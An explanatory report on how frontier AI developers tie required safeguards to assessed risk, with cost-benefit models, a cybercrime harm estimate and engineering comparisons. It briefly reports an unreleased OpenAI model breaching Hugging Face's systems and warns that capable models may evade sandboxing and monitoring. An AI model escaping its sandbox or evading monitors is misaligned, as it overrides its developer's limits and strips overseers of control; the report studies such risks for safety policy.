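# How AI developers tie safeguards to assessed risk, and who can see or compel those safeguards

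## What a safeguard function is

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for their own conduct. These rules typically require a company that judges a model dangerous enough in some respect to have stronger protections in place before it trains the model further, uses it or releases it. The rules cover severe dangers, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction, help with large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their makers' intentions.

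When Anthropic was about to release its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, its tests had not settled whether the model crossed a threshold in the company's rule on safeguards. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outscored an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that served as stand-ins for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. These results did not prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out. It therefore released Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and went on testing whether the model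 needed them. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

OpenAI made much the same decision two months later about its ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would apply the protections for that level of danger anyway. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.) Fortune (2025) reported that the protections included refusals of prompts that might help someone make a weapon and systems that pass suspect requests to experts.

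A developer is an organisation that trains AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Deployment means putting a model to use. It is internal when only the developer's own staff and systems use the model, and external when customers or the public do. A model is aligned when it behaves as its developer intends. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from a model. Which safeguards make sense depends partly on the model's stage of development or use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs research with sandboxes (closed computing environments), internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's actions, and external deployment with protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

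The Opus 4 decision followed a rule that works like a mathematical function, assigning an output to each input. If *r* is the assessed risk of a model and *S* is the set of safeguards its developer must have in place, then *S = f(r)*, where *f* is the developer's rule. For Opus 4, *r* was "we cannot rule this out", *f* was Anthropic's policy, and *S* was the ASL-3 protections. This report calls *f* a "safeguard function", which is not an industry term. Developers write safety frameworks, documents that state their thresholds, the safeguards each threshold triggers, and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory.

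The term "safeguard function" distinguishes three reasons a dangerous model might be released with weak protection. Someone may have underrated the danger, the rule may require little even when the danger is plain, or the assessment and the rule may both have been sound but the developer never installed the required safeguards.

### The input: assessed risk

Assessed risk is the risk that a particular assessor assigns to a model on particular evidence. It may be higher or lower than the true risk, and two assessors may disagree, but the rule can only use the assessed value. Anthropic's policy accounts for this uncertainty. Anthropic explains that the higher standard applies both to models that reach a threshold and to models that it has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less than Opus 4, a model in the same family, and Anthropic judged that it was not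 near the threshold, so the same rule did not require ASL-3 for it.

One model usually produces several inputs, because developers assess each kind of danger separately. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was at "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale, for cybersecurity, and at "High", one level down, for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement.

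The input also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. Anthropic's first assessment of a model uses the world of 2023 as a fixed baseline, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta instead measures marginal risk, looking for outcomes that existing tools, including rivals' models, do not already make possible. A model released after several similar ones could therefore count as dangerous on Anthropic's baseline but as adding almost no risk on Meta's.

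A capability test measures how well a model does on a set of tasks. A risk assessment is a judgement about harm, so it must also consider who might misuse the model, what else stands in their way and how well the safeguards hold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop these rules, described the gap between the two in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A direct test of the risk would give determined people without expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, have them try to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with laboratory work on a harmless substitute. That work is slow and expensive, so most tests are much simpler, such as a set of hard questions about biology.

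These simple tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them very probably cannot do the real task. If a model passes, the assessor can no longer use the tests to rule out that ability, but has learned little about whether the model has it. This was roughly the situation with Opus 4. Anthropic later explained its decision by saying that, because of better scores, it could no longer confidently rule out the model giving real help to people with basic training.

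A high score can also overstate the help that users get. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early variant scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%. The calculation leaves out every question the model refused, so the score measures what the model can do when it answers. Users of the public product would also encounter refusals.

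A full risk assessment is an argument rather than a test score. For example, the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings bases its overall judgement on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Few such judgements are numerical. Nuclear engineers can often start from the historical failure rates of components, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but AI developers have little historical data and rely on qualitative estimates or experts' guesses. So *r* is usually a category or a sentence, and is less precise than the notation above may suggest.

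### Risk before and after safeguards

Let *H(S)* be the expected harm from a model with safeguards *S* in place. Unmitigated risk is the value of *H* with no safeguards, and residual risk is *H(S)*, the risk that remains with the safeguards working. Developers need to estimate both, at different times. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of threshold, applied in sequence. An "enabling capability" threshold identifies models that could make extreme harm possible if released without additional safeguards. A second threshold determines whether such a model, with its safeguards on, is safe enough to deploy or train further.

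If a rule took residual risk as its only input, a well-protected model would score low, the rule would then require only weak safeguards, and the developer could remove the protection that had produced the low score. Using unmitigated risk as the input avoids this circularity, and residual risk then serves as a check on the result. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, used both measures. According to Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, but it tied the security of the model itself to the score before mitigation.

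SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how an outside tester can measure the difference safeguards make. OpenAI supplied the same underlying model in several configurations: one without any biological safeguards, one with only the outer filters switched off, and others with everything on. On a benchmark of hazardous requests, the fully protected versions refused every time. With the outer filters off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same condition. Nearly all of the product's protection on this benchmark therefore came from the outer filters, and a user who got around them would have met almost no resistance. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters. Refusal rates on one benchmark cover only a small part of residual risk. To argue that the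 overall residual risk is acceptable, a developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

### The output: required safeguards

The mildest common safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. It was part of ASL-2, the baseline level under which Anthropic had released all its models before Opus 4. For Opus 4, the company added classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and the model's answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring to look for attacks that got past the classifiers, and it pays outside researchers who report general-purpose ways of defeating them.

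Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters. Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls under ASL-3. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would probably attract attention.

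A developer can also restrict who gets the model. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development with the same weights as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On one test of hazardous biological knowledge it refused 9.4% of the questions, against 29.2% for Astra, but only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported. OpenAI loosened refusals while tightening access. The function's output is therefore a set of measures, and whether one set is stronger than another can be a matter of judgement. The strictest measures are to keep the model in-house or to stop training it.

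### The rule that connects them

Karnofsky calls the rule an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, the developer will delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. In his example for the Carnegie Endowment, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%, and imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. Y requires that the developer deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and keep the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

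Karnofsky thinks the rule appeals partly because people who disagree about the future can agree on it. If dangerous capabilities arrive soon, it requires safeguards soon, as those who expect them early would want, and if they arrive late or never, it requires little beyond testing in the meantime. He also thinks this kind of rule works well for catastrophes that a developer can foresee and prevent, but poorly for harm that builds up from many small incidents.

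Real rules are less complete than the example. Google DeepMind's first framework described dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards but did not fix which safeguards went with which levels, so the company filled in that part of the function case by case. Anthropic's account of Opus 4 leaves unclear whether the higher standard is required when a model's risk is uncertain. According to one passage, Anthropic must apply that standard whenever it has not shown that a model is sufficiently far below the line, but according to another, its policy merely allows it to err on the side of caution. The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold a company to its rule, because the company can drop a precaution it chose freely with less explanation than one the rule required.

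### Where the rules came from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Karnofsky worked with METR on the definition. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework soon after. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they would keep risk within those thresholds, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model.

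Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine define capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Three companies therefore promise safeguards without a capability threshold that an outsider could use to tell when those safeguards are required.

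### Seeing the function, and compelling it

These rules began as promises that companies made about their own conduct, which leaves open how anyone else can check them. To check a decision like the one on Opus 4, an outsider may need to see the rule, the input (the assessed risk), the output (the safeguards), and the evidence behind both the input and the claim that the safeguards work. Anthropic published its threshold, its finding that it could not rule out the danger, and a long description of its safeguards. It withheld details of the weapons scenarios it had prioritized, saying they might encourage misuse. That is a respectable reason, but readers must still take part of the assessment on trust. Someone who saw the rule and the safeguards but not the assessed risk could not tell whether the company's own policy had required more safeguards.

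Compelling a safeguard is a separate power, and it can take three forms. The first is forcing a developer to disclose its rule, its assessments or its evidence. The second is forcing it to follow the rule it wrote. California's Senate Bill 53, in the text that METR quotes, obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer under that kind of duty still chooses how strict the rule is, and may be able to relax it later. The third is imposing a particular safeguard, such as a filter, an access limit or a ban on release, regardless of the developer's rule. Whoever holds this third power, whether a board of directors or a government, has to judge for themselves how dangerous the model is and how much protection is enough.

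## Why higher assessed risk should require stronger safeguards

The notation *S = f(r)* doesn't specify how the safeguards *S* should change as the assessed risk *r* rises. In their frameworks, developers assume that *f* is monotone, meaning that a model with a higher assessed risk should never get weaker safeguards than a model with a lower one. Two different arguments support this assumption, but they can imply different limits on how much risk a developer may leave in place, and both rest on premises that fail in some realistic cases.

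### A fixed ceiling on residual risk

Suppose a regulator, or a company's board, limits the expected harm from any one model. The argument then has three premises:

1. A model has unmitigated risk *U*, and safeguards remove a share *s* of it, leaving a residual risk of *U(1 − s)*.
2. Residual risk may not exceed a ceiling *T*.
3. The ceiling is the same for every model, however capable.

The first two premises give *U(1 − s) ≤ T*, which rearranges to

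*s ≥ 1 − T/U*.

A model whose unmitigated risk *U* is already at or below *T* needs no safeguards. Above *T*, safeguards must remove a share of the risk equal to 1 − *T/U*. Because *T* is fixed, that share rises towards 100% as *U* grows.

With *T* = 1, a model with *U* = 10 needs safeguards that remove 90% of the harm, rising to 99% at *U* = 100 and 99.9% at *U* = 1,000. The maximum leakage, *1 − s*, is the share of harm that can get through, and it falls tenfold at each step, from one part in 10 to one in 100 to one in 1,000. A filter that was just good enough for one model therefore lets through ten times the permitted share on a model ten times as dangerous, even if it works equally well on both. An error in *U* carries through in the same proportion. An assessor who puts *U* at 100 when it is really 1,000 will accept 99% protection and leave a residual risk of 10, ten times the ceiling.

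The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A developer that accepted a residual risk of 1 from a model with *U* = 10, and then 10 from a model with *U* = 100, could keep the same 90% filter indefinitely.

Published frameworks mostly leave *T* undefined. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm without giving a probability, and a ceiling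 on expected harm needs both a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets an implicit one through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders have trouble examining that implicit tolerance or noticing when it loosens.

A good reason to keep the ceiling *T* fixed is that a death caused by a powerful model is as bad as a death caused by a weak one. But a powerful model may also do much more good, and people accept larger risks from things that are more useful to them. A fixed ceiling also does not account for the cost of safeguards.

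### The least total cost

Those costs can be considerable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, and OpenAI says that its newer safety requirements slow its releases. The second argument drops the ceiling and chooses the level of protection that makes harm and safeguard costs together as small as possible. If *C(s)* is the cost of removing a share *s* of the harm, including any benefits that users lose, the developer should minimise

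*U(1 − s) + C(s)*.

At the minimum, *C′(s) = U*, so the developer adds protection until a little more would cost as much as the harm it prevents. If *C* is convex, meaning that each further percentage point of protection costs more than the one before, then *C′* rises with *s*, and a larger *U* requires a larger *s*. Differentiating the condition gives *ds/dU = 1/C″(s)*, which is positive.

The ordering holds even without convexity. Let *s₁* minimize total cost at risk *U₁*, and let *s₂* minimize it at a higher risk *U₂*. By definition, *s₁* costs no more than *s₂* at *U₁*, and *s₂* costs no more than *s₁* at *U₂*. Adding the two inequalities cancels every *C* term and leaves *(U₂ − U₁)(s₂ − s₁) ≥ 0*. Since *U₂* is larger than *U₁*, *s₂* cannot be smaller than *s₁*. Convexity makes the rise smooth, but the conclusion depends on the cost curve staying the same when the model changes.

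A particular cost curve connects this argument to the first. Suppose each halving of leakage costs the same amount, so that going from 10% to 5% costs as much as going from 1% to 0.5%. Then *C = −k ln(1 − s)*, where *k* is a constant that measures how expensive protection is, and each halving costs about 0.69*k*. The condition for the minimum becomes *k/(1 − s) = U*, and multiplying through by *1 − s* gives

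*U(1 − s) = k*.

Residual risk settles at *k* for every model whose unmitigated risk is above *k*, so the developer behaves as if it had a ceiling even though it never adopted one. With *k* = 1, the required shares are again 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Raising *U* from 10 to 1,000 adds 990 units of unmitigated harm but increases the cost of safeguards by only about 4.6.

Costs may rise faster than that. If *C = k·s/(1 − s)*, the same method gives a residual risk of *√(kU)*. With *k* = 1, a model with *U* = 100 then gets 90% protection and leaves a residual risk of 10, while a model with *U* = 10,000 gets 99% and leaves 100. Safeguards still get stronger as danger rises, but not by enough to keep residual risk constant. With these costs and *T* = 1, both models are unacceptable under the first argument but acceptable under the second, as the best available trade-off between risk and cost.

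A developer pays for its own safeguards, while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. If the developer counted only a tenth of that harm, it would stop adding safeguards at *C′(s) = U/10*. With the constant cost per halving, this would leave a residual risk of 10*k* instead of *k*. A company can therefore give more dangerous models more protection and still have safeguards that are far too weak at every level of risk.

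### An estimate for cyberattacks

Few people have tried to put a number on *U*. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, did so for cybercrime. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

*expected harm = N × P × h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

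The calculation starts with an outside estimate that cybercrime does about USD 500 billion of harm a year, divided among ten types of attack. For each type, it uses an assumed number of extra attempts made with AI and an assumed success rate. For phishing that steals account details, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year. AI adds 20%, or 16 million attempts, and 12% of those succeed. Each success does USD 10,000 of damage, for a total of USD 19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, AI adds 5,000 attempts, 60% succeed, and each success does USD 4 million of damage, for a total of USD 12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten runs. The extra harm from all types of attack totals USD 67.9 billion a year if the public can use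 a model of that ability through an ordinary programming interface.

Anterola and colleagues use as their benchmark the USD 1 billion of damage that California's Senate Bill 53 treats as catastrophic. The estimate is 67.9 times that amount, so to stay under the benchmark, safeguards would have to cut harmful exposure to about 1.5% of what open public access allows. In the terms of the first argument, *T/U* is about 1.5% and *s* is about 98.5%. With a benchmark of USD 500 million, exposure would have to fall to about 0.74% of the open-access level.

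Anterola and colleagues warn that their inputs are "author-calibrated priors for illustration" and should not decide any release. They adjusted the ten baseline figures to add up to USD 500 billion, a total with a 90% confidence interval from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. The permitted exposure falls from about 7% at the low end of that interval to about 0.7% at the high end. The legal benchmark also concerns a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of crimes, most of them small.

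The estimated harm rises with the model's success rate, as the theory predicts, but not by much. It would be about USD 49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated attack and about USD 55.9 billion for one that completed it in two runs out of ten. The required protection rises from roughly 98.0% with no successes to 98.5% with six in ten. Nearly three quarters of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and common malware, which the simulated attack does not measure. If these priors are roughly right, better data on ordinary online crime would change the result more than a better test of elite hacking.

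The figures for different kinds of release are just as tentative, but they show how demanding a 1.5% target is. Anterola and colleagues assume that safety filters on a public interface would leave USD 39.3 billion of expected harm, more than half of the original. Limiting access to vetted customers would reduce the expected harm to USD 0.32 billion, and keeping the model inside the company would reduce it to less than USD 0.01 billion. They regard only internal use as clearly below the benchmark, and treat the figure for vetted customers as a target for auditors to test.

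### Building the ordering into a rule

A real decision-maker does not automatically follow either argument. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) gives a formal condition under which a policy is monotone. The paper proposes a system, also called CENTRY, that watches an AI in use and intervenes when the risk changes. The system rates the risk from datasets, hardware and models separately, each from 0 to 1, and the theorem covers one source at a time.

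The theorem requires a list of possible interventions ranked from weakest to strongest, *c⁽⁰⁾ ≤ c⁽¹⁾ ≤ … ≤ c⁽ᴸ⁾*. It also requires a policy *π* that divides the ratings into tiers, where a higher tier never has a weaker intervention. Then for any two ratings *ρ₁ ≤ ρ₂*,

*π(ρ₁) ≤ π(ρ₂)*.

So a higher estimated risk cannot lead to a weaker intervention. This follows almost directly from the premises, because the designer sets the ordering by hand. Banerjee and Raju note that a designer can enforce the ordering in a policy made of written rules, but acknowledge that it is "not guaranteed for an unconstrained learned policy".

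CENTRY can also learn its policy by minimising a weighted sum of prediction error, risk above the set budgets and the cost of intervening. A learned policy might respond to a higher risk rating with a milder intervention if it modelled strong interventions as costly and largely ineffective. A committee that decides each case afresh could come to do the same. In both cases, a written, binding rule is needed to ensure that safeguards never weaken as assessed risk rises.

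### Two engineering rules

Engineers settled on written versions of both arguments long before AI developers needed them. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, works from a ceiling. Engineers estimate the risk of a hazard without the safety system, decide what risk is tolerable, and derive from the gap how reliable the system must be. The standard sorts the answer into four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels correspond to these average probabilities of dangerous failure when something calls on the system:

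| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure on demand | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

For systems that operate constantly, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. Level 1 corresponds to between one failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours, and level 4 to between one per 100 million hours and one per billion hours.

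The last column of the table is *s* from the first argument. The 98.5% from the cybercrime estimate would fall in level 1, the least demanding band. The comparison is loose, though, because a shutdown valve does not face an opponent. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks, but people who attack an AI model's filters look for inputs the filters miss and reuse them. A filter that stops 99.9% of a test set may stop none of the requests from someone who has found a way around it.

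In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers speak of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution over whether an employer could reasonably have done more, the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on the employer.

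The words "grossly disproportionate" shift the second argument towards safety. Suppose an employer must keep spending until the next precaution costs *d* times as much as the harm it prevents. The stopping point then moves from *C′(s) = U* to *C′(s) = dU*. If each halving of leakage costs the same, the residual risk falls from *k* to *k/d*. With *d* = 10, the employer may leave only a tenth of the risk that plain cost-benefit analysis would allow.

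The two rules differ most when protection is either very cheap or very expensive. For a model with *U* = 10 and a ceiling of 1, 90% protection satisfies the ceiling, even if going to 99% would cost almost nothing. ALARP would require that improvement. When protection is extremely expensive, ALARP alone would tolerate a high residual risk that a ceiling would forbid. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore uses both. Under its guidance, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally intolerable, and ALARP applies below those limits. Developers' frameworks resemble a ceiling rule, but most don't set a numerical limit.

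### When safeguards weaken as models improve

The cost argument holds only if the cost curve for safeguards stays the same when the model changes. More capable models can shift that curve, because some of the abilities that make a model dangerous also help it defeat its safeguards. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring, and to act on its own for long periods, could undermine the company's ability to track and limit all its other risks. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI has also said that more capable models are harder to monitor, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* from РБК-Україна.

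This can reverse the ordering. Suppose a filter costs 2 and removes 90% of the harm from a model with *U* = 10. Total cost is 1 + 2 = 3 with the filter and 10 without it, so the filter is worth having. A stronger model with *U* = 100 evades the filter so easily that the filter removes only 1% of the harm. Total cost is then 99 + 2 = 101 with the filter and 100 without it. A developer who minimises total cost would drop the filter for the stronger model, giving the more dangerous model less protection.

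The list of options omitted withholding the model, which is also a safeguard. Suppose withholding forgoes 40 in benefits and removes all the harm. For the weaker model, the filter is still the better choice, since a loss of 3 is less than 40. For the stronger model, withholding means a loss of 40, compared with 100 for releasing it with no filter. The developer then moves from a filter to withholding as the danger rises, so higher risk again leads to a stronger safeguard. The ceiling argument supports the same conclusion. If the best available safeguards remove 99% of the harm and *T* = 1, a developer may release models up to *U* = 100. If those safeguards weaken and remove only 95%, the limit falls to *U* = 20, and the developer must withhold any model above it.

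In its framework, OpenAI says it will halt further development of models that reach the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Stelling and colleagues likewise think every framework should commit the company to pausing when it cannot reach the controls it requires. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and called for stronger safeguards. The company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

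An unreleased model can still cause harm, as when one broke into Hugging Face. Keeping a model from the public prevents most misuse by customers, but does much less to prevent theft or harmful actions by the model during training and testing. The last safeguard against those dangers is to stop running or training the model, so rules should include that step as well as withholding release.

### Restrictions that also hurt defenders

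A model that finds flaws in software also helps the people who repair them. If a restriction keeps out attackers and defenders equally, the developer should base it on net harm, which is the unmitigated harm from attackers, *U*, minus the harm defenders would prevent with full access, *B*. Suppose one model has *U* = 10 and *B* = 2, and another has *U* = 20 and *B* = 19. Attackers could do twice as much damage with the second, but its net harm is 1, compared with 8 for the first, so it should have the lighter restriction. If *B* exceeded *U*, any restriction of this kind would do more harm than good. This is a counterexample to a rule based only on *U*.

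One reply is to base the rule on net harm, which preserves the ordering. Whether that changes the answer in practice depends on how large *B* is. Anterola and colleagues set defensive benefits to zero in their main estimate. They then test partial offsets to the harm from phishing, fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. A 50% offset lowers the total from USD 67.9 billion to USD 43.1 billion, and a 75% offset lowers it to USD 30.7 billion. Even if defenders cancelled all of this harm, about USD 18.25 billion would remain from more skilled attacks, and safeguards would have to remove about 94.5% of that to meet the USD 1 billion benchmark. This result depends on their judgement that defenders gain most against common crime, for which they cite no measurements, and a large defensive gain against skilled intruders could change it.

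The better reply is to make restrictions selective, so that *s* can rise for attackers while defenders keep their access. OpenAI did something like this in biology when it limited GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organisations. In the cybercrime estimate, vetting customers cuts the exposure of low-skilled attackers to 0.1% of what open access gives them, but leaves state-backed attackers with 9%, because they can pose as legitimate users. Both percentages are guesses. The disagreement between those who want tight limits and those who want broad access for defenders therefore depends partly on how often vetting admits attackers or rejects legitimate users, which auditors could measure.

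### Risks without a common scale

"Higher risk" also needs a common scale, which may not exist. Anterola and colleagues count harm from cyberattacks in dollars and harm from biological weapons in casualties. For AI that automates AI research, they look for capability rising at five times its earlier rate over at least three months, instead of counting dollars or casualties. They could convert deaths to dollars using the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, but they avoid doing so for biology because people would dispute the conversion. If one model poses more cybersecurity risk and another poses more biological risk, nobody can say which has the higher risk overall, and monotonicity doesn't determine how the developer should treat one relative to the other.

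The usual solution is a weaker ordering, in which one model counts as riskier than another only if it is at least as risky on every scale and riskier on at least one. The developer sets a separate ceiling for each scale and applies every safeguard that any ceiling requires. If one model is riskier for cybersecurity and another for biology, each gets the protections for its own risk, and nobody has to rank the two. Banerjee and Raju build CENTRY's risk budgets this way. Datasets, hardware and models each have a limit, and the system must intervene when any one of them exceeds its limit, even if the others are below theirs.

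When each source of risk has its own ceiling, a developer can stay within every limit and still impose a large total risk, because the risks add up. Banerjee and Raju bound the total by the sum of the budgets plus a term for interactions between the sources, and say that for complex systems someone may have to estimate that term instead of assuming it is small. Safeguards can also conflict. Keeping a model in-house reduces misuse by outsiders but leaves the company free to use it to speed up its own AI research, which Anterola and colleagues connect with concentration of power and loss of control. To address both kinds of risk, a rule would also have to limit internal use.

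### When a rival releases without comparable safeguards

The most disputed exception is one that OpenAI added to its rule in April 2025. OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attaches four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

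The argument for the clause is based on marginal risk. Suppose OpenAI's model has *U* = 100 and *T* = 1, so it needs 99% protection. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no protection. Most attackers can now get what they want from the rival's model, so an unprotected OpenAI model would add only 5 to the harm in the world. Applied to that figure, the ceiling requires only 80% protection. On this view, the rule is still monotone because only its input has changed, and still requiring 99% protection would burden OpenAI's users while protecting very few people.

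But the same model, with the same capabilities, now gets weaker safeguards in a more dangerous world. The calculation also assumes that the rival's model stays available with weak filters. If the rival withdraws its model or repairs its filters, attackers will move to OpenAI's, where 20% of the original harm still gets through. That is 20 units, or twenty times the ceiling. A developer could then tighten its safeguards again, provided it had kept control of the model and had not released the weights.

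Marginal harms can also accumulate. If each developer may add 1 unit of harm to what the others have already done, twenty developers may add 20 units without any of them breaking its rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time. OpenAI's conditions slow this but don't rule it out, because several adjustments could each fall short of a "meaningful" increase and still add up to one. The "more protective" condition is weak for a similar reason, since the minimum it sets is just above the rival's level and falls when the rival's level does.

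A fixed baseline would stop that slide, and OpenAI already uses one elsewhere in the same document. Its "High" threshold for biology compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, so a rival's release in 2026 does not make OpenAI's model count as less dangerous. The marginal-risk clause undoes part of this by letting the required safeguards change while the assessment stays the same. It would be more consistent to keep both fixed and treat a rival's careless release as a reason to act against the rival.

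That leaves a careful developer at a commercial disadvantage, which is the strongest reason for having some such clause. Anterola and colleagues would reduce the pressure by setting common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check, while leaving any company free to be stricter. OpenAI has since moved in that direction, according to РБК-Україна. It proposed shared capability thresholds at which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further, partly so that cautious companies do not lose out. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

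## How thresholds turn assessed risk into required safeguards

The formula *s ≥ 1 − T/U* raises the required protection with every slight increase in unmitigated risk. Developers' frameworks instead sort models into a few bands, and the required safeguards change only when a model moves between bands.

### Why companies use steps

Safeguards take time to build, and many can't be partly implemented. For example, a company either encrypts its stored models or doesn't. A company that knows well ahead what the next level will require can start that work before a model gets there. OpenAI writes in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that this was the original purpose of its Preparedness Framework, which it wanted as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning its response. The framework's High threshold for AI self-improvement works mainly as a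 deadline. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical.

A step is also easier to check than a curve. An auditor can find out whether a model passed a stated test and whether the listed safeguards were in place. To audit a curve, the auditor and the company would have to agree on a number for *U*, and the cybercrime estimate showed how uncertain such numbers are. Steps also let people decide on safeguards before they have a finished model and a launch date to defend. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company cut its scale to two levels so that each would correspond to specific commitments.

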